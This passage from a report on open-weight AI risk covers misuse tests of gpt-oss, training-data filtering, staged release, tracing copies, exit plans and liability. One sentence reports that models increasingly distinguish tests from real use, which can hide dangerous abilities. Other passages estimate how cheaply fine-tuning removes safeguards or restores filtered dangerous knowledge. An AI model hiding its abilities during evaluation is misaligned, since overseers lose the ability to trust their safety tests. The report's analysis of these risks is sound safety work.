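The researchers compared them with o3, one of OpenAI's best hosted models at the time. OpenAI had judged that o3 could not give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss did slightly better than o3 on one and worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, the two were about equal. The hacking version scored below o3 on every test and was hardly better than the original.

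The altered version of gpt-oss was generally a little better at biology than open models from other developers. The researchers had not altered those models in the same way, so gpt-oss probably added less than the comparison suggests. They concluded that the added risk was small, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their results noisy, and that a team with better tools might have got more capability out of the model. A bigger problem is that the estimate reflects the techniques of 2025, but people will still have the weights when better techniques exist. OpenAI can repeat the test then, but if the result is worse, it can't take the model back. A developer therefore needs a wider safety margin for open weights than for a hosted model.

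*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that many developers do not say what kind of misuser they have in mind. A test showing that a model is of little use to a novice provides almost no evidence about how useful it would be to a state laboratory. Zhang recommends that developers specify the misuser's skills, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time before they start testing.

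Even a well-specified test can miss a danger. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, as saying that current tests cannot show that an AI system is safe. In February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may stay hidden until after release.

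Independent review addresses a different weakness, which is that the developer usually wants to release the model. SecureBio's tests provided some outside evidence on gpt-oss, but OpenAI still made the decision. A reviewer who can only query a model also learns little about what it could do after others modify it, so a proper audit of an open-weight model requires access to the weights.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

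Developers can also remove dangerous material from a model's training text. Every copy then has the same gap in its knowledge, so nobody has to find the copies to make them safer.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on unfiltered text. For the others, they removed documents about biology that might help someone make a weapon. The stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. In the final stage, a milder version used a small AI classifier to keep harmless documents that the word list had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

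In the harder of two test formats, the filtered models scored no better than chance on the withheld subjects, and their general knowledge did not decline. The researchers then trained them on the missing material. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as safeguards added to a finished model withstood.

O'Brien and colleagues give several limits:

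- The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied along with a question. A second safeguard helped against this, but no combination withstood every attack they tried.
- The models were weak for their size and handled only text, and the tests were multiple-choice questions on relatively harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge.
- Filtering seems to work for precise facts, but not for tendencies such as writing abusive text.

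The protection also depends on how hard the missing data is to get. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had a suitable dataset. Getting the dataset is harder, since the one in the experiment, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make.

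Maiwald and colleagues studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Most of the relevant data for these models is public. Leaving all viral proteins and their close relatives out of the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. But further training on the missing sequences restored the ability for at most $80, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion weights.

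That model took roughly three to six times as much computing to restore as one with 650 million weights, so the computing needed rose roughly in proportion to size. If this continued up to a trillion weights, restoring a model would cost $16,000 to $26,000. This extrapolates a long way from an unusual kind of model, but it suggests that the cost would stop amateurs but not well-funded groups.

Rathi and Radford (2026) report more encouraging results in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and compared removing individual words and phrases from the training data with removing whole documents. Removing words and phrases left their largest model as poor at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a thirtyfold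 cut in computing power. Both methods worked better in larger models.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further by suppressing medical knowledge while the model learned everything else. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a model with 1 billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone. The models in both studies were hundreds of times smaller than the largest open ones, and neither study used dangerous knowledge.

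Removing only some of the hazardous material from a model's training data may have no effect. For gpt-oss, OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half, yet Wallace and colleagues found the model no worse at biology than o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without this cut. Hacking knowledge may be harder to filter out than biology knowledge, because what a model needs to know to attack software is largely what it needs to know to write and repair it.

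### How a government institute ranks the methods

*Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025) gives the best guesses of technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute about which methods work, putting filtering and full-access audits first.

| Method | The institute's view |
|---|---|
| Filtering training data | One of the two most important, though difficult with web-scale data |
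| Audits with full access to the weights | One of the two most important, because auditors can test altered versions |
| Safeguards added to a finished model | Quickly and cheaply undone at present |
| Filters and monitors supplied with the model | Easy to disable, but useful against accidents and unskilled misuse |
| Tracing copies | Useful, though people can evade it with some effort |
| Staged release | Lets the developer watch the effects of each stage |
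| Withdrawing and replacing a model | Cannot undo the release, but slows its spread |

The institute had just helped carry out the *Deep Ignorance* study, so it may have been inclined to rate filtering highly. Its researchers also worked on the less encouraging protein study a year later. Full-access audits have held up better because they do not depend on any one safeguard lasting.

### Releasing in stages

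A staged release gives a model to a few users first and to more as evidence comes in. This keeps p high because most of the use is still to come when someone finds a fault.

OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, a text generator it announced in February 2019. Citing the risk of fake news and spam, it at first published only the smallest of four versions. It released larger versions in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But two Brown University graduates had already published their own copy of the largest version in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing. The danger turned out to be small, so the episode mainly shows that a developer can control the release schedule only while nobody else can build the same model.

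Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Vetted security partners evaluated it in controlled settings, then more people got access through Z.ai's own service, and the company published the weights once its safety evaluations were complete. This account comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, a safety organisation. The framework recommends full publication only if the risk is broadly acceptable even after people alter the model. It suggests restricted access or a staged release for a riskier model, and no release if the risk is unacceptable.

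| Stage | What it can reveal | Whether the developer can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | Dangers the developer thought to look for | Yes |
| Vetted partners | Weaknesses that skilled outsiders find | Yes, if the partners do not hold the weights |
| Public hosted access | Rare faults and unexpected uses | Yes |
| Published weights | What people do with altered versions | No |

By the rule of three, 300 testers would probably encounter a fault that affects 1 user in 100, but finding one that affects 1 in a million takes about 3 million users. A developer can reach that many users by hosting the model first, but still needs worst-case tests before the last stage of release.

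A June 2026 executive order in the United States added a possible stage in which developers can voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days. The law firm Pillsbury says that this period comes before release to other trusted partners, which may be well before public release, and that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

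*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that the White House had completed its framework for these tests. The White House had not published the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not judge how thorough the tests were. Government testers may know about attacks that a company does not, and they can use classified tests of hacking ability. But unless the plan has changed since August, the framework leaves out open models, where testing might matter most.

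Release stages that involve handing over the weights are fragile. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. If each of 50 partners has a 1% chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak is about 40%. A single leak is enough to defeat the staged release, because anyone can copy the file. Law-abiding users then have to wait for the official release while others can already get the model. Partners who use the model on the developer's computers never receive the weights, so they cannot leak them, although someone could still steal the weights from the developer.

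### Tracing copies

A carmaker can identify a recalled car by its serial number. Developers can similarly mark a model by hiding a watermark in its weights, a pattern meant to survive when someone alters the model. Researchers can also infer a model's ancestry by comparing its weights or behaviour with those of known models. Both methods could help a site such as Hugging Face find renamed and altered copies of a withdrawn model, which would raise c for copies on public sites.

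Neither method reaches a copy on a private computer or disables anything. Tse and colleagues note that people can defeat both with some effort, so tracing works best on people who mean no harm.

False matches could also overwhelm a large site. Suppose it hosts 2 million models, of which 8,000 descend from the withdrawn one. A test that recognises 95% of the descendants and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 7,600 models correctly and almost 20,000 by mistake. The site would need to run a second, more careful test before it removed anything, as laboratories did when they checked the last apparent traces of StarLink maize.

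Tracing can also help investigators after an attack by showing which model the attacker adapted. Other developers might then know what to watch for, even if it is too late to stop the attacker's copy.

Some researchers are working on models that run only after an authorised party supplies a key. Such a lock would do more than a label, because it could give the developer something like an off switch. According to Tse and colleagues, nobody has yet demonstrated this for a frontier model. It would also make users depend on a provider again, which many users of open weights want to avoid.

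### Keeping a system removable

When an organisation has built a system into its work, the problem is k, the cost of removing it. The organisation can lower k beforehand by keeping alternatives ready. The Pentagon had not done this when it relied on a single model.

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have an exit strategy for any outside computing service they rely on for a critical or important function, so that they can leave the supplier without disrupting their business. They must identify alternatives and plan how to move their data and services to them. The contract must also provide for an adequate transition period, during which the supplier keeps the service running. A hosted AI model that does important work for a bank would normally come under these rules.

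The Act requires firms to test their exit plans "sufficiently", but does not specify how. A bank might move a live service to another supplier for a weekend, or its managers might only talk through the plan in a meeting. Banks rarely publish the results, so there is little public evidence that anyone rehearses a complete exit.

The British bank TSB's experience shows why a full rehearsal matters. In April 2018, after years of preparation, TSB moved its customers from computer systems run by its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. The data arrived intact, but the platform failed, and many of the bank's 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. Service did not return to normal until December. TSB paid £32.7 million in compensation, and regulators fined it £48.65 million. An emergency recall would leave far less time to prepare than TSB had for this move, which took place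 on a date the bank had chosen.

A second supplier costs money every year but may be needed only once. Suppose an AI system saves an organisation $10 million a year. If the system is removed and the organisation has to find and install a replacement from scratch, that takes 30 weeks and costs about $5.8 million in lost savings. Switching to an alternative it has already tested takes two weeks and costs about $0.4 million. Keeping that alternative ready for $200,000 a year is then worthwhile if the yearly chance of a forced removal is above about 4%. The organisation has to run some real work on the second model, or its staff will discover the problems only when they need it. The second model also doesn't help if it has the same fault as the first.

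The last resort is to have staff do the work without AI, and they need practice to be able to. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite positioning. An office that switched its AI off for one working day a month would give up about 5% of the AI's benefit, but it would learn which tasks it could still do, and staff would keep some of their skills. A hospital could start with a few low-risk tasks, since practicing without AI can harm patients.

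### Liability and insurance

Liability law can compensate victims even when a product's harm is irreversible, and it gives companies a reason to be careful beforehand. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. But in most cases a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available while the product was under its control. Many of the harms that recalls are meant to address come from such defects.

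It is also unclear who should pay when an open-weight model causes harm. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Someone who substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer, but a victim may be unable to find that person or show which model they used. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible for harmful modifications made after release.

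Liability also fails when the damage is more than the company can pay. Takata went bankrupt in 2017, and the asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville in 1982. The trust that took over Johns-Manville's debts to victims later cut its payments to 10% of the value of each claim, and then to about 5%. A company with $10 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can pay for at most 2%. Its owners therefore have too little reason to prevent the largest disasters, because other people bear the losses beyond the first $10 billion.

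Compulsory insurance can raise that limit, and an insurer may demand safety measures before it agrees to cover a company. But insurers need data on past losses to set a price, and they rely on their customers not all claiming at once. If 1,000 customers each have an independent 1% chance of a claim each year, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year and will rarely get more than 20. If they all use the same AI model, and it has a 1% chance each year of failing for all of them at once, the insurer will usually have no claims, but in about one year out of 100 it will have 1,000.

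The United States dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The owner of each large reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. Reactor owners therefore have a financial interest in one another's safety, and AI developers might too under a similar scheme. The law caps the industry's liability at that total, and Congress would have to decide how to compensate victims for anything beyond it.
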